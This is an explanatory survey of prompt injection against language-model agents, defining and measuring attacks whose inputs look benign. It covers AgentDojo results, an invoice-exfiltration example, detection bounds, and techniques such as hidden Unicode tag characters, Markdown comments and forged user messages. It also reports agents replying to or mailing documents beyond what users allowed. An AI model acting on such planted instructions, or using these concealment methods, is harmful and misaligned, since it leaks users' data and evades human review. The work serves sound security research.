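# Attacks on language-model agents that keep inputs looking benign: definitions and measurement

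## How language-model agents read outside text, and how that text can attack them

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to carry out tasks with software tools. It can search a mailbox, read a file, book a hotel or move money, and it picks each step after reading the result of the last one. Much of what it reads, such as emails, web pages and files, comes from people other than its user or developer. Any of them can try to steer the agent by putting instructions in that text, an attack called prompt injection. Some injections are obvious to anyone who opens the file, but others pass as ordinary content when a user, a human reviewer or an automatic filter checks them. Researchers often define and measure these benign-looking attacks differently.

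Deployed products have proved vulnerable. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of how such attacks are built, lists several confirmed cases, including EchoLeak, which extracted data from Microsoft 365 Copilot without the victim clicking anything. The survey also cites a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found more than 12,000 injections, about one per 100,000 addresses.

### The agent loop

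Suppose an office worker asks an agent to summarise an invoice from a supplier. The request goes first to the runtime, the ordinary program that surrounds the model. The runtime combines the request with the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and descriptions of the available tools, and sends all of this to the model. The model returns a tool call, a short structured text that names a tool and its inputs, in this case the file reader and the name of the invoice. The runtime executes the call, adds the result (the text of the invoice) to what it sent before, and sends the longer text back to the model. The model then either issues another call, perhaps to look up the matching purchase order, or writes the final reply, which ends the run.

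Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Will the User Ever Know?*, write one turn of this loop as

$$A_{t+1} = \pi(S_t), \qquad O_{t+1} = \mathrm{Exec}(C_{t+1}).$$

The state $S_t$ holds the user's task and every action and tool result up to step $t$. The policy $\pi$, in practice the model, turns that state into the next action $A_{t+1}$, made up of reasoning text and the tool calls $C_{t+1}$. Executing those calls yields the next observation $O_{t+1}$. The state only grows, so any text that enters it remains there at every later step.

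*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) identifies the tool call as the point where text turns into action. In the standard agent loop, the user sees only the final reply, not the reasoning, tool calls or results. An agent can therefore return a faultless summary of an invoice after making unrelated tool calls that the user never sees. Many agents also keep a memory. *Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes a step before planning in which the agent fetches relevant entries from a database. Through this step, text from an old session can return in a new one.

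### One context for everything

The developer's instructions, the user's request and the retrieved data all reach the model as a single body of text, its context. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), contrasts prompt injection with an older attack, SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by ensuring that the database engine can never interpret the input as an instruction. A language model has no such separation between data and instructions. It predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from all the tokens so far, whoever supplied them. The NCSC thinks it very possible that nobody will ever mitigate prompt injection as completely as SQL injection.

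Vendors try to give different parts of a model's input different weight. Damianakis and Psounis summarise several companies' documents as a ranking of authority, with the provider's and developer's instructions near the top, the user's message in the middle, and tool results, web pages and retrieved documents at the bottom with no authority. But a model has to learn this ranking, and it can fail to apply it.

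An attack's success rate can depend on where its text enters the model's context. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, put the same attack text either in a tool's output or in the tool's description, which also enters the context. Gemini-3-Flash carried out the attacker's task in 8.8% of trials with the text in the output and in 74.6% with the text in the description. GPT-4.1 showed the opposite pattern, with 54.9% for the output and 6.8% for the description.

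### The invoice, edited twice

An attacker could edit the invoice before it arrives to make the agent email a copy to an outside mailbox. The action the attacker wants is the injected task, and the summary the user asked for is the user task.

In a blatant version, the attacker adds a line that orders any AI assistant to stop its work and send the file to that mailbox. Anyone reading the page can see that the line doesn't belong there. In the inconspicuous version, a line among the payment terms, written in the supplier's usual tone, says that copies of processed invoices go to the same mailbox. A bookkeeper might miss it, since it doesn't mention a machine and looks odd only to someone who knows the supplier's real contact details. Even if a bookkeeper would miss the line, an agent may or may not act on it.

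*The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document that asks its reader to send the completed report to an address below. If the user wanted a summary, that sentence is content to report, but if the user asked the agent to do whatever the document says, sending the report is part of the job. A list of suspicious phrases will not settle such cases, because the wording is the same in both.

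An attacker can also aim for a result that resembles a correct answer, and *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies injections of this kind. In the invoice example, the result could be a summary with every detail right except the amount due. Such a result may look ordinary even when the text that caused it does not, which is one reason "benign" needs its own definition.

### Neighbouring terms and a formal statement

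The invoice is an example of *indirect* prompt injection, in which the hostile text arrives in data that the agent retrieves, and the user is a victim. In *direct* prompt injection, the text arrives in the user's message, usually because the user is the attacker, and it overrides the developer's instructions.

A jailbreak is an attempt to make a model produce content that its makers trained it to refuse. Damianakis and Psounis define a jailbreak by its goal and an injection by its mechanism, so one text can be both. Data poisoning corrupts data that a system learns from or later looks up. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, includes poisoning in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, along with evasion and privacy breaches. A backdoor is a hidden rule that changes a system's behaviour only when a chosen trigger appears. Attackers often plant backdoors during training, though Zhang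 and colleagues also plant one in an agent's system prompt.

The usual formal statement, in Damianakis and Psounis's version, starts from a context $C = \langle s, u, d \rangle$, where $s$ stands for the system prompt, $u$ for what the user wrote and $d$ for the data segments, such as files and tool results. The attacker writes a text $x$ of $k$ tokens from the model's vocabulary $V$, and the operation $\mathcal{T}(C, x)$ inserts it into the user message or into one of the data segments. The attacker then seeks

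$$\sup_{x \in V^k} \; \Pr_{R \sim \mathrm{LLM}(\mathcal{T}(C,x))}\big[\mathrm{JUDGE}(R, O) = \mathrm{True}\big].$$

The model reads the altered context and produces a response $R$, which can vary from run to run. A judge decides whether $R$ meets the attacker's objective $O$ and breaks the rules set by the system prompt or the user. The attacker looks for the text of the given length that is most likely to succeed. In the invoice example, $s$ holds the developer's instructions, $u$ is the request for a summary, $d$ contains the invoice, $x$ is the added line, and $O$ is to get a copy into the attacker's mailbox.

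No experiment computes this quantity. With fifty tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000 there are about $10^{250}$ candidate texts, so testing a handful of fixed injections gives at most a lower bound, subject to sampling error. The formula also leaves the judge unspecified, and studies define it differently. For agents it is usually a program that inspects tool calls or their effects, but researchers disagree over what should count as success. The formula has no term for how $x$ looks, so it treats blatant and inconspicuous text the same way. A study of benign-looking attacks therefore has to add a restriction on which texts the attacker may use.

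A study must also specify a threat model, a description of what the attacker wants, knows, controls and may try. In Lee and colleagues' study, the attacker controls the content of tool results but cannot see the system prompt or the tool definitions. In *AutoPI*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) let the attacker know the user's exact task, watch each run and revise after a failure, a setting they call deliberately permissive. Zhang and colleagues let the attacker add tools to the agent's toolkit. In *FORK*, Man, Shang and colleagues (2026) let the attacker rewrite even the user's message before the agent sees it. The invoice example assumes a much weaker attacker, who writes the text of one document, can guess that an office agent will read it, and cannot see what happens afterwards.

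### AgentDojo

Many later studies run their attacks in the test environment that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *AgentDojo*. It simulates four working environments, each with its own tools, made-up data and set of tasks, called a suite.

| Suite | What the agent handles | User tasks | Pairs in 2024 | Pairs in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | email, calendar, cloud files | 40 | 240 | 560 |
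| Slack | team messages, web pages, files | 21 | 105 | 105 |
| Travel | flights, hotels, restaurants, car hire | 20 | 140 | 140 |
| Banking | transfers, statements, bills | 16 | 144 | 144 |
| Total | | 97 | 629 | 949 |

A test case pairs one user task with one injected task from the same suite. In the banking suite, one user task, similar to the invoice example, is to pay a bill stored in a text file, and one injected task is to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account. The environment has marked slots where an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes that the attack text goes into those slots, surrounded by realistic content.

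After the run, one fixed function checks whether the agent completed the user task, and another checks whether it completed the injected task. Both mainly compare the state of the simulated accounts before and after the run. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because a successful injection might hijack the judge too.

*SecOPD* (2026) and Lee and colleagues used the version with 949 pairs. All the growth since 2024 is in Workspace, whose share of the pairs has risen from 38% to 59%, so an average over all pairs gives heavy weight to email and calendar work.

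AgentDojo has three basic measures. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes with no attack present. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test cases in which the attacker's goal is met:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} y_j,$$

where $y_j$ is 1 if the injected task succeeded in case $j$ and 0 if it did not. Utility under attack is the share of cases in which the agent still completes the user task with the injection in place.

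Papers define utility under attack differently. Debenedetti and colleagues count a run only if the agent completes the user's task without adversarial side effects. *SecOPD* counts any run in which the user's task succeeds, and notes that this measure and ASR are not mutually exclusive. If an agent summarises the invoice correctly but also mails it to the attacker, the run adds to ASR under both definitions, but to utility under attack only under *SecOPD*'s.

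### How the 2024 attacks fare now

AgentDojo's main original attack presents the injected task as an important message that the agent must deal with before the user's request. In 2024 it succeeded against GPT-4o in 47.7% of cases overall and 92% of those in the Slack suite. Wording mattered a good deal. When the attack addressed GPT-4o as Claude, its success rate fell from a baseline of 45.8% to 23.7%. The original results table, which *CorrGRPO* (2026) reproduces, also lists success rates of 33.9% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and about 1% against Command-R+. Command-R+ completed only a quarter of the user tasks even without an attack, so its low rate is not evidence of resistance. Debenedetti and colleagues found that weak models often failed at the attacker's task even when they tried to follow the injected instructions.

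The fixed attacks have nearly stopped working against the strongest models of 2026. Man and colleagues measured success rates of 0.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol with no added defence. Gong and colleagues gave seven models AgentDojo's injected tasks as bare instructions, without the original wrapping. Success rates ranged from 0.0% to 2.2% on a single attempt, and from 1.5% to 5.9% when success on any of three attempts counted.

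The change is not universal. Qwen3-Next-80B was still at 32.7% in Man and colleagues' test, and *AutoDojo* (2026) reports only that DeepSeek-v4-Pro is below 10%. The older GPT-4.1 had an unweighted average of 47.0% across the four suites in *Kairos* (2026), which would be about 40% if weighted by the 949 pairs.

A near-zero success rate for these attacks doesn't show that a model resists other attacks in the same environment. *SecPO* (2026) ran an automated search with up to 800 attempts on each of 80 AgentDojo cases. The search succeeded against GPT-5.5 in 11.3% of cases and against Gemini 3.1 Pro in 90.0%. Man and colleagues used their own test set, in which the attacker adapts, and report attack success rates of 66.3% and 73.9% for the two models that had looked almost immune. Adaptation explains only part of that increase, because their attacker could also alter the user's message and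 had five attempts per scenario instead of one.

Gong and colleagues raised attack success rates without any adaptation. They kept AgentDojo's user tasks but used injections that asked for results close to the correct one, such as a recurring payment with the right amount and recipient but a start date one day late. Within three attempts, these injections succeeded at between 7.5% and 32.4% of the test positions, depending on the model. All seven models had higher attack success rates on these near-correct targets than on the original ones, though the comparison is not exact because most of the new targets were checked by matching a tool call and the original ones by the state of the environment.

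## What it means for an attack to look benign

Whether the added line in the invoice stands out depends on who reads it and what they know about the supplier. A claim that the attack "looks benign" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies four things: the inspector who judges the input, the inspection view (everything that inspector sees), the unit inspected (one message, a set of inputs or a whole run), and the class of legitimate inputs used for comparison. An attack is benign-looking if the inspector, given that view, would accept the unit as an ordinary member of that class.

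Changing any of the four can change the verdict. The last column below gives a plausible, rather than measured, judgement of the altered invoice in each case.

| Inspector | View | Unit | Comparison class | Likely judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary clerk | printed page | one invoice | invoices in general | ordinary |
| Bookkeeper who knows the supplier | printed page | one invoice | this supplier's earlier invoices | odd: the mailbox is new |
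| Filter trained on known attack phrases | extracted text | one invoice | business documents | ordinary |
| Security analyst | log of tool calls | whole run | runs where the user wanted a summary | odd, if the agent sent an email |

Human inspectors differ in effort as well as knowledge. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, point out that a person's ability to tell an altered image from the original depends on how much time they have and whether they want to find a difference. Language skills and technical background also matter, so Chang and colleagues call an injected instruction directly interpretable only when they state which reviewer they mean.

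Software inspectors can also miss attacks. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) tested two versions of Prompt Guard, Meta's injection classifier, on 8,400 business emails. Half contained a clause suggesting that the user's assistant already had permission to reply, and the other half had a neutral clause in its place. The classifiers' AUROC scores were 0.43 and 0.59. AUROC measures how often a classifier gives a higher score to a random email with the permission clause than to a random email without it, and guessing gives 0.5. Neither kind of email contained the "ignore all instructions" phrasing that such classifiers learn to catch, so the result applies to these two classifiers and not to everyone who might read the emails.

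The view matters because the user and the agent often see different things. A comment in a web page's source code doesn't appear in the browser window, but an agent that reads the source will receive it. In the invoice example, the added line appears in both views. The view also determines whether the inspector has access to the user's request, which a filter that receives only the invoice lacks.

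Whether an attack looks benign can depend on the unit being checked, such as a single input or the log of a whole run. An attacker can split a request between an invoice and a later email so that neither looks odd alone. Chang and colleagues note that defences that check each input separately may miss such attacks. The log of a run can also expose an attack, for example by showing that the agent sent an email when it only needed to write a summary.

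The comparison class, meaning the documents an input is judged against, is the detail most easily left out. Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026) observe in *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* that instructions are common in ordinary data: emails contain requests, manuals contain commands and legal texts quote obligations. A sentence that tells its reader to send something somewhere is therefore unremarkable among business documents in general, but it may be the only such sentence in one supplier's last fifty invoices.

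### Small perturbations and their critics

In the 2010s, researchers who attacked image classifiers mostly replaced the human inspector with a number. They took an image $x$ with the correct label $y$ and searched for a small change $\delta$ that would make the classifier err:

$$\delta_{adv} = \underset{\|\delta\|_p < \epsilon}{\arg\max}\; L(x+\delta,\, y).$$

Here $L$ measures how wrong the classifier's answer is, and the norm $\|\delta\|_p$ measures the size of the change across all pixels. The limit $\epsilon$ was meant to keep the altered image looking like the original. Gilmer and colleagues found these rules, or close variants, in well over fifty papers on defences.

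They objected that the norm is a poor proxy for human perception. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel is hard to notice but usually produces a large $\delta$, and two images equally far from an original can look very different from each other. They also looked for a real product or service that an attacker would need an undetectable change to attack, and found no compelling example. For example, someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over.

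Gilmer and colleagues proposed classifying attackers by the inputs they may submit. An *indistinguishable perturbation* must match a particular starting input that the attacker did not choose, while a *non-suspicious input* only has to look like a real input. Their other categories cover attackers who must preserve the content of a given example, such as a pirated boxing match; attackers who must deliver a payload, such as an advertisement in spam; and attackers with no constraint.

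The same distinction applies to the invoice. A bookkeeper who holds the supplier's own copy can compare the two and find even one changed digit. Without that copy, the altered page only has to pass as an invoice. Most benign-looking injections are non-suspicious inputs in this sense, but they must also divert the agent. A limit on the number of changed characters would be even less useful here than the pixel limit was for images, since one changed digit in an account number can redirect a payment, while a rewritten paragraph may do no harm.

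In clean-label poisoning, the inspected input is the training data. The attacker contributes correctly labeled examples, so an inspector who checks the labels finds no mistake, but a model trained on these examples later makes the error the attacker wants. The unit of inspection is one training example with its label.

### "Clean", "stealthy", "covert" and "hidden"

In 2026 "clean" also became a term for attacks on agents. *The Clean Attack Problem*, an essay by Harsh Verma on the website of the RSA Conference, a security trade event, describes attackers who compromise a system through a series of actions that each look legitimate. Its example is the 2023 breach of MGM Resorts, in which attackers persuaded a help desk to reset credentials and then moved through the company's systems with valid accounts.

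A longer copy of *The Clean Attack Problem* on another site keeps this account but begins with a definition that the RSA Conference version lacks. It defines a clean attack as an *input* that has correct syntax, fits the declared task, complies with every observable policy, and resembles legitimate operator instructions, but still aims to lead the agent away from the operator's goal. The longer copy therefore uses "clean attack" for both a single input and a sequence of actions.

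An attack can look benign in one sense but not the other. The inconspicuous invoice line could count as a clean input, but the resulting run would look wrong to anyone who saw the agent email a stranger after being asked for a summary.

Some of the five conditions are also more useful than others. Correct syntax excludes almost nothing, since the blatant version of the invoice is grammatical too. "Observable" policy has no clear meaning until someone specifies the observer. Resemblance to operator instructions suits an attack that arrives in a user's message, but an invoice written like a developer's instructions would stand out among invoices. The last condition concerns the attacker's aim, which no inspector can see. The middle three conditions don't determine whether a text qualifies on their own, but they could serve as a checklist if the definition also specified an inspector, what the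 inspector sees and a suitable comparison class.

Elsewhere "clean" often means there is no attack. *The One-Pixel of Reasoning* (Hu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a model's "clean accuracy", its score on inputs to which the attacker has added nothing. In clean-label poisoning, by contrast, the attacker has crafted the example and only the label is clean.

"Stealthy" also has no settled meaning. *StealthBench* (Dawson and Wood, 2026) applies it to the behavior of agents that carry out security tests, regardless of how their inputs look. Three language-model judges read the complete log of each run to check whether the agent leaked passwords it found, set off alarms or left other traces. Each of the eight agent models solved the task without a stealth failure in at most 54% of runs. Work on backdoors uses the word for a property of the input, as in the "stealthy trigger" of *CleanSheet*,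 a method for planting backdoors in neural networks.

*CleanSheet* also uses "hidden" for the dormant effect of a backdoor. Chang and colleagues call content hidden when the inspection view leaves it out. Gilmer and colleagues discuss "hidden voice commands", which are sounds that a voice assistant obeys and that a bystander can hear but not understand. Lee and colleagues call a successful attack "covert" if the agent's final reply does not reveal it, even if the injected text was blatant.

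One workable convention is to reserve "benign-looking" for inputs that pass a stated inspection, "hidden" for content missing from a stated view, and "covert" for successful attacks that the agent's final reply does not disclose. An attack can have any combination of these properties.

### A distributional definition

Statistics offers a way to make "accept as ordinary" precise. Let $P_L$ be the distribution of legitimate units as they appear in a given view, and $P_A$ the distribution of attack units in the same view. A detector flags some set $E$ of possible units. Its hit rate is $P_A(E)$, the share of attacks it flags, and its false-alarm rate is $P_L(E)$, the share of legitimate units it flags. The total variation distance, which *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) uses for a related problem, is the largest gap between the two distributions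 over any set:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P_A, P_L) = \max_E \big|P_A(E) - P_L(E)\big|.$$

The detector's set $E$ is one of those over which the maximum runs, so for every detector

$$\text{hit rate} - \text{false-alarm rate} \;\le\; \mathrm{TV}(P_A, P_L).$$

*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) gives an equivalent inequality: the false-alarm and miss rates sum to at least $1 - \mathrm{TV}$. The paper is about distinguishing machine-written text from human writing, but the inequality holds for any two distributions.

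Suppose the distance between altered and genuine invoices is 0.1 and the company tolerates a false-alarm rate of 1%. The hit rate can be at most 0.01 + 0.1 = 0.11, so even an ideal detector misses at least 89% of the attacks. The problem is worse when attacks are rare. If they were as rare among incoming documents as the injections in the web scan mentioned earlier, about one in 100,000, a million documents would contain ten attacks. The detector would catch about one of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms.

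"Looks benign" can mean two things, which the bound separates. An attack looks benign *to one inspector* if that inspector's hit rate barely exceeds its false-alarm rate. It looks benign *in a view* if the distance itself is small, which means that no inspector with that view can do much better than guess. The second claim is stronger, so evidence for the first is not enough to establish it.

A distance $d$ limits the AUROC of any detector to $\tfrac12 + d - \tfrac{d^2}{2}$, and *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) shows that some pairs of distributions reach this limit exactly. At $d = 0.1$ the limit is 0.595. Prompt Guard's AUROC of 0.59 therefore implies a distance of at least about 0.09, ignoring sampling error, but sets no upper limit on it. The true distance between the two groups of emails is probably much larger, since one group repeatedly suggests prior permission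 and the other does not. A classifier trained to look for that difference might separate them well.

Three of the four details in the definition correspond to terms in the bound. The comparison class determines $P_L$, and the view determines what the distributions range over. Removing information from a view cannot increase the distance, so a printed page cannot reveal more than the file that produced it. Adding information, such as the supplier's payment history, may reveal a good deal more.

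The unit matters because evidence accumulates. Suppose one in ten altered invoices contains something that never occurs in a genuine one, and the other nine are perfect imitations. For a single invoice the distance is 0.1. For a batch of ten independent invoices from the same attacker, the distance rises to the chance that at least one contains such a sign, which is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 0.65. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* makes the same point about a Twitter account, which is easier to identify as a bot from many posts than from one. The distance grows this way only if the whole batch comes from the attacker. With one altered invoice among a hundred genuine ones, it is still 0.1.

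The definition is hard to apply because nobody has the full distribution of legitimate invoices, and an attacker who learns about a detector will change $P_A$. The distance also describes a population of attacks, so we can infer little from it about any single text. For example, if half the attacks are blatant and half are perfectly disguised, the distance is about 0.5, although it would be about 1 for the blatant half alone and 0 for the disguised half.

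Using the bound also requires both error rates for the same decision. Hu and colleagues added one sentence, meant to be true to the source but misleading, to medical abstracts and to code under review. In one medical setting, language-model judges identified the added sentence in 7.5% of cases and raised false alarms on 25.6% of untouched inputs. One rate should not be subtracted from the other, because they describe different decisions: a hit required the judge to find the exact sentence.

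### Can a perfect imitation be an attack?

When the distance between attack inputs and legitimate inputs is zero, the two look identical. A natural objection is that such an input is legitimate, and that calling it an attack adds nothing.

Some sentences, like the earlier one about sending a completed report, are a command under one user request and content under another. These sentences seem to support the objection. Hermon and colleagues describe a product review that contains an instruction-like sentence. An agent that translates the review should translate the sentence too, while an agent that summarises the review may mention or omit the sentence but must not let it steer the summary. The text is the same in both cases, so no property of the text can make it an attack.

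Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework*, extend the argument to the actions that attackers want. One author went through all 45 injected tasks in AgentDojo and WASP, a test environment for web agents, and constructed a plausible scenario in which each task would be legitimate. A user could need to change the recipient of a recurring payment because their landlord switched banks. Sending passport and bank details to an outside address could be part of a visa application through an agency the user hired.

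This exercise shows that the action alone cannot prove an attack, but not that attacks and legitimate requests are statistically close. If users very rarely ask to send their passport details to a stranger, a detector that flags every such request would make few mistakes. No detector can be perfect when every attack has a legitimate counterpart, but the best detector will be poor only if those counterparts are common.

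Appearance and authorisation are separate properties, which answers the objection. Two invoices can have identical text, including the line about copies. In one case, the supplier keeps an archive at that mailbox and has told the customer so. In the other, an attacker added the line to collect the company's documents. Emailing a copy is acceptable in the first case and a data leak in the second because of who wrote the line and what the user permitted. An inspector who sees only the page can't know either fact, and so must treat the two invoices alike.

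Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian turn this into a theorem. They take two states of the world, $w^+$ in which an action is appropriate and $w^-$ in which an attacker has produced the same appearance and the action is inappropriate. The agent makes the same observation $o$ in both, where $o$ includes its memory, the user's request and the result of every check it ran. Whatever its policy, it then performs the action with the same probability $p$ in both states, so

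$$\underbrace{p}_{\text{acts in the attack state}} + \underbrace{1-p}_{\text{refuses in the legitimate state}} = 1.$$

An agent that sends the copy 30% of the time leaks the document in 30% of the attack cases and fails the user in 70% of the legitimate ones. This is the total variation bound at a distance of zero, with the agent as the detector.

The theorem is conditional, so it proves less than the paper's title suggests. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say that such pairs need not exist in every deployment and that further checks can remove them. If the agent can look up the supplier's registered contacts or ask the user, the two invoices no longer produce the same observation. How much the theorem matters in practice depends on how many of an agent's decisions rest on claims it cannot check. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect that number to grow as agents gain autonomy, but the theorem does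 not prove this.

Their email experiment shows that a model can handle authorisation badly even when the relevant fact is in its input. The agent received each email with a user request that either allowed only reading or allowed a reply. When the request was read-only, Llama 3.3 70B still replied to 54.0% of the emails that claimed prior permission and 49.8% of the neutral ones, so the misleading clause raised the failure rate by only about four percentage points. A version of the model trained with SecAlign, a method for resisting injections, replied more often, to 88.2% and 85.1% respectively.

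Agents can also act on permission that only appears to come from the user. In a further test on 150 scenarios, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian let an attacking model revise its emails against an assistant built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The attack success rate rose from 0.67% with the original emails to 96.7% with the revised ones. The successful emails most often included a forged earlier message from the user. The assistant had treated a plain claim of permission as someone else's assertion, but it accepted the forged message as the user's own instruction.

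Treating every instruction-like sentence as hostile can also make a model ignore text it should process as data. Hermon and colleagues measured this by inserting questions into documents so that obeying, processing and ignoring the added text would give different outputs. If the task is to list the universities in a passage and the added text asks which state Stanford is in, a model that obeys answers "California", one that processes the text as data adds Stanford to the list, and one that ignores it leaves Stanford out.

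Across 1,168 such cases, Llama 3.3 70B did not obey the question 47.8% of the time and did not drop it 96.5% of the time. With SecAlign, the figures were 99.3% and 71.0%. Much of the added security came with lost content, which an attack success rate alone would not show. The inserted questions were harmless and fixed in advance, so the figures measure how models treat instruction-like text, not how well they resist a determined attacker.

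### Definitions by source, task and action

If text alone cannot settle what counts as an attack, the definition has to draw on context. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, base theirs on where an instruction came from, what the user wanted and whether the resulting action serves that aim. Let $x$ be an input that acted as an instruction for the action $a_t$, and let $\mathcal{L}(x)$ be the set of sources it came from. $S_{auth,t}$ is the set of authenticated sources at that step, such as the logged-in user. The function $H_a$ equals 1 if the action, given the earlier steps $\mathbf{Tr}_{t-1}$, serves the user's objective $o_0$, and 0 if it does not. Indirect prompt injection occurs when

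$$\exists\, s \in \mathcal{L}(x):\; s \notin S_{auth,t} \quad\text{and}\quad H_a(a_t, \mathbf{Tr}_{t-1}, o_0) = 0.$$

Text is an injection only if it meets both conditions, neither of which depends on how the text looks. A recipe website is not an authenticated source, but when a user asks an agent to follow the recipe, setting the oven to the stated temperature serves the request, so the instruction is not an injection. The line in the invoice example meets both conditions because it comes from an outside document and emailing a copy does not help produce a summary.

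The difficulty is deciding what the objective is. The framework paper describes a recipe page that tells a shopping agent which of the user's stored payment methods to use. The paper treats this as a security violation, even though the purchase serves the user's request, because it holds that only the user may choose a payment method. But its formal rule for source authorisation accepts an instruction from an unauthenticated source whenever the action serves the objective, so the rule would allow the page's choice of card.

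The same problem arises in ordinary invoice fraud. Suppose a user asks the agent to pay an invoice on which an attacker has replaced the supplier's account number. The transfer serves the user's objective if that objective is "pay this invoice", but not if it is "pay the supplier what we owe". Whether the transfer counts as serving the user therefore depends on how precisely someone describes what the user wanted, and users rarely spell that out.

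In their later position paper, *Agent Security Needs Redefinition*, Siu and colleagues define indirect prompt injection as an agent acting on a command from a source that the deployer has not authorised, whatever the action is. This resolves the payment-method case, but read literally, it also counts following a recipe from a website as an injection, unless the user's request counts as authorising the website. It also fits the altered account number poorly, because an account number is data, not a command.

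Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian start instead from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy under which a flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of its setting. They describe an agent's action by its sender, its receiver, the person or organisation the information concerns, the type of information or action, and the condition under which the flow is allowed. For the invoice, the sender is whoever wrote the added line, the receiver is the outside mailbox, the information concerns the company and its supplier, and the type is a full copy of a financial document. The condition is not met, because the user asked only for a summary. This framework can also cover the changed account number, as a false statement about the receiver. It does not settle which norms apply, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that reasonable people disagree about some of them.

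All three definitions rely on facts that a running agent may not have. The framework paper uses an idealised function to trace an action to the input that caused it, and real systems can only approximate that function. This is less of a problem in experiments, because researchers know which text they planted and which task they assigned, so they can label an attack without judging its appearance. Outside the laboratory, they usually lack that information. A scan of the web counts only the injections its method detects, so its total leaves out attacks that the method classifies as benign.

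## Attacks that hide or disguise an instruction

Some injections contain the attacker's full instruction. They get past an inspector because the inspector doesn't see the text, because the text reads like part of the user's task, or because the agent doesn't act on it until a later request. In the invoice example, the attacker could put the line about copies where it doesn't appear on the printed page, word it as a payment term, or have the agent store it and act on it next month.

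### Instructions missing from the human view

Most of the injections found on the web are invisible to visitors. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) found 15,387 injections by combining their scan of 1.2 billion addresses, mentioned earlier, with results from two search engines for internet-connected servers. About 70% were in places that a browser never displays, such as comments, metadata and HTTP headers (technical lines that a server sends ahead of a page). Another 2,703 were in the page body but hidden by styling, such as text in the background colour. Only 236 were visible. Most of the remaining injections had disappeared by the time the team checked.

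These counts probably exaggerate how much attackers prefer hiding. The search used 3,963 known attack phrases, so it would have missed an instruction written in ordinary business language. Site operators had themselves placed about 81% of the injections found in the main crawl, and many were attempts to identify AI crawlers or keep them from reusing content, not attacks on users.

These injections rarely worked when Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise 100 of the affected pages, each in four formats. The models followed the injected instruction in 3.9% of runs on extracted plain text, and in 0.2% to 1.1% of runs on formats that preserve the page's structure.

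Hidden text is more worrying in a file that the agent is supposed to obey. An agent skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that a user installs to teach an agent a procedure. The agent keeps a short description of each skill in its context and loads the full file when a task calls for it. Embrace The Red's February 2026 blog post *Scary Agent Skills* demonstrates an attack on a skill that users would have good reason to trust. In it, a security researcher adds an instruction to a security skill from OpenAI's curated collection, using Unicode tag characters, which ordinary editors don't display.

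A reviewer who opened the altered copy would see only the original text. Claude also received the invisible characters and could read them. When a user invoked the skill, the agent printed a fixed phrase and ran a command that downloaded and executed a script. The researcher had switched on automatic approval for such commands, so no human had a chance to refuse.

A program that reads character codes can detect the hidden text. The researcher wrote a scanner that flags long runs of tag characters, and it found nothing malicious in OpenAI's published collection. By 10 February, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was consistently detecting the hidden text and refusing to follow it, although the claude.ai website had no such protection for skills on 9 February.

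To measure how often hidden characters work, Graves (2026), in *Reverse CAPTCHA*, hid a second instruction in trivia questions and counted how often five models gave the hidden answer. With no hint that hidden text existed, the models gave that answer at most 1.1% of the time without tools, and between 0% and 11% of the time with a tool for running code. When the prompt also explained the encoding, the most susceptible combinations of model and encoding reached 98% to 100%. Graves points out that an attacker who controls only a document cannot add that explanation to the prompt, so the low figures are the better guide to such an attacker's chances. Hidden text may work better in skills than in trivia questions, because agents load skills in order to follow them, but this experiment did not test that.

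Filtering out invisible characters is a direct remedy, but some have legitimate uses in Indic scripts and emoji. Graves therefore recommends removing the specific patterns that carry hidden text.

An attacker can also hide an instruction written in ordinary characters by putting it in a comment. Developers write skills in Markdown, a plain-text format that programs can turn into a formatted page, and that page doesn't show comments. In *When Skills Lie*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) appended a comment containing malicious instructions to a legitimate skill, then asked DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.5-Air to format some code. A reviewer reading the formatted page would see only the original guidance, but the comment was readable in the raw file, which the models received. Both models produced output that named tools for inspecting the user's system or reading sensitive files, which neither had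 done with the clean skill. When given a short prompt to treat skills as untrusted and report hidden instructions, both wrote that they would ignore the comment.

The study is small, with one request, two models and a yes-or-no result for each condition. No tool ran. Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the output named any of three tools, one of which reads files, and a code formatter may need to do that anyway. The defensive prompt specifically mentioned hidden instructions, so its success is weak evidence that it would work against instructions in plain view.

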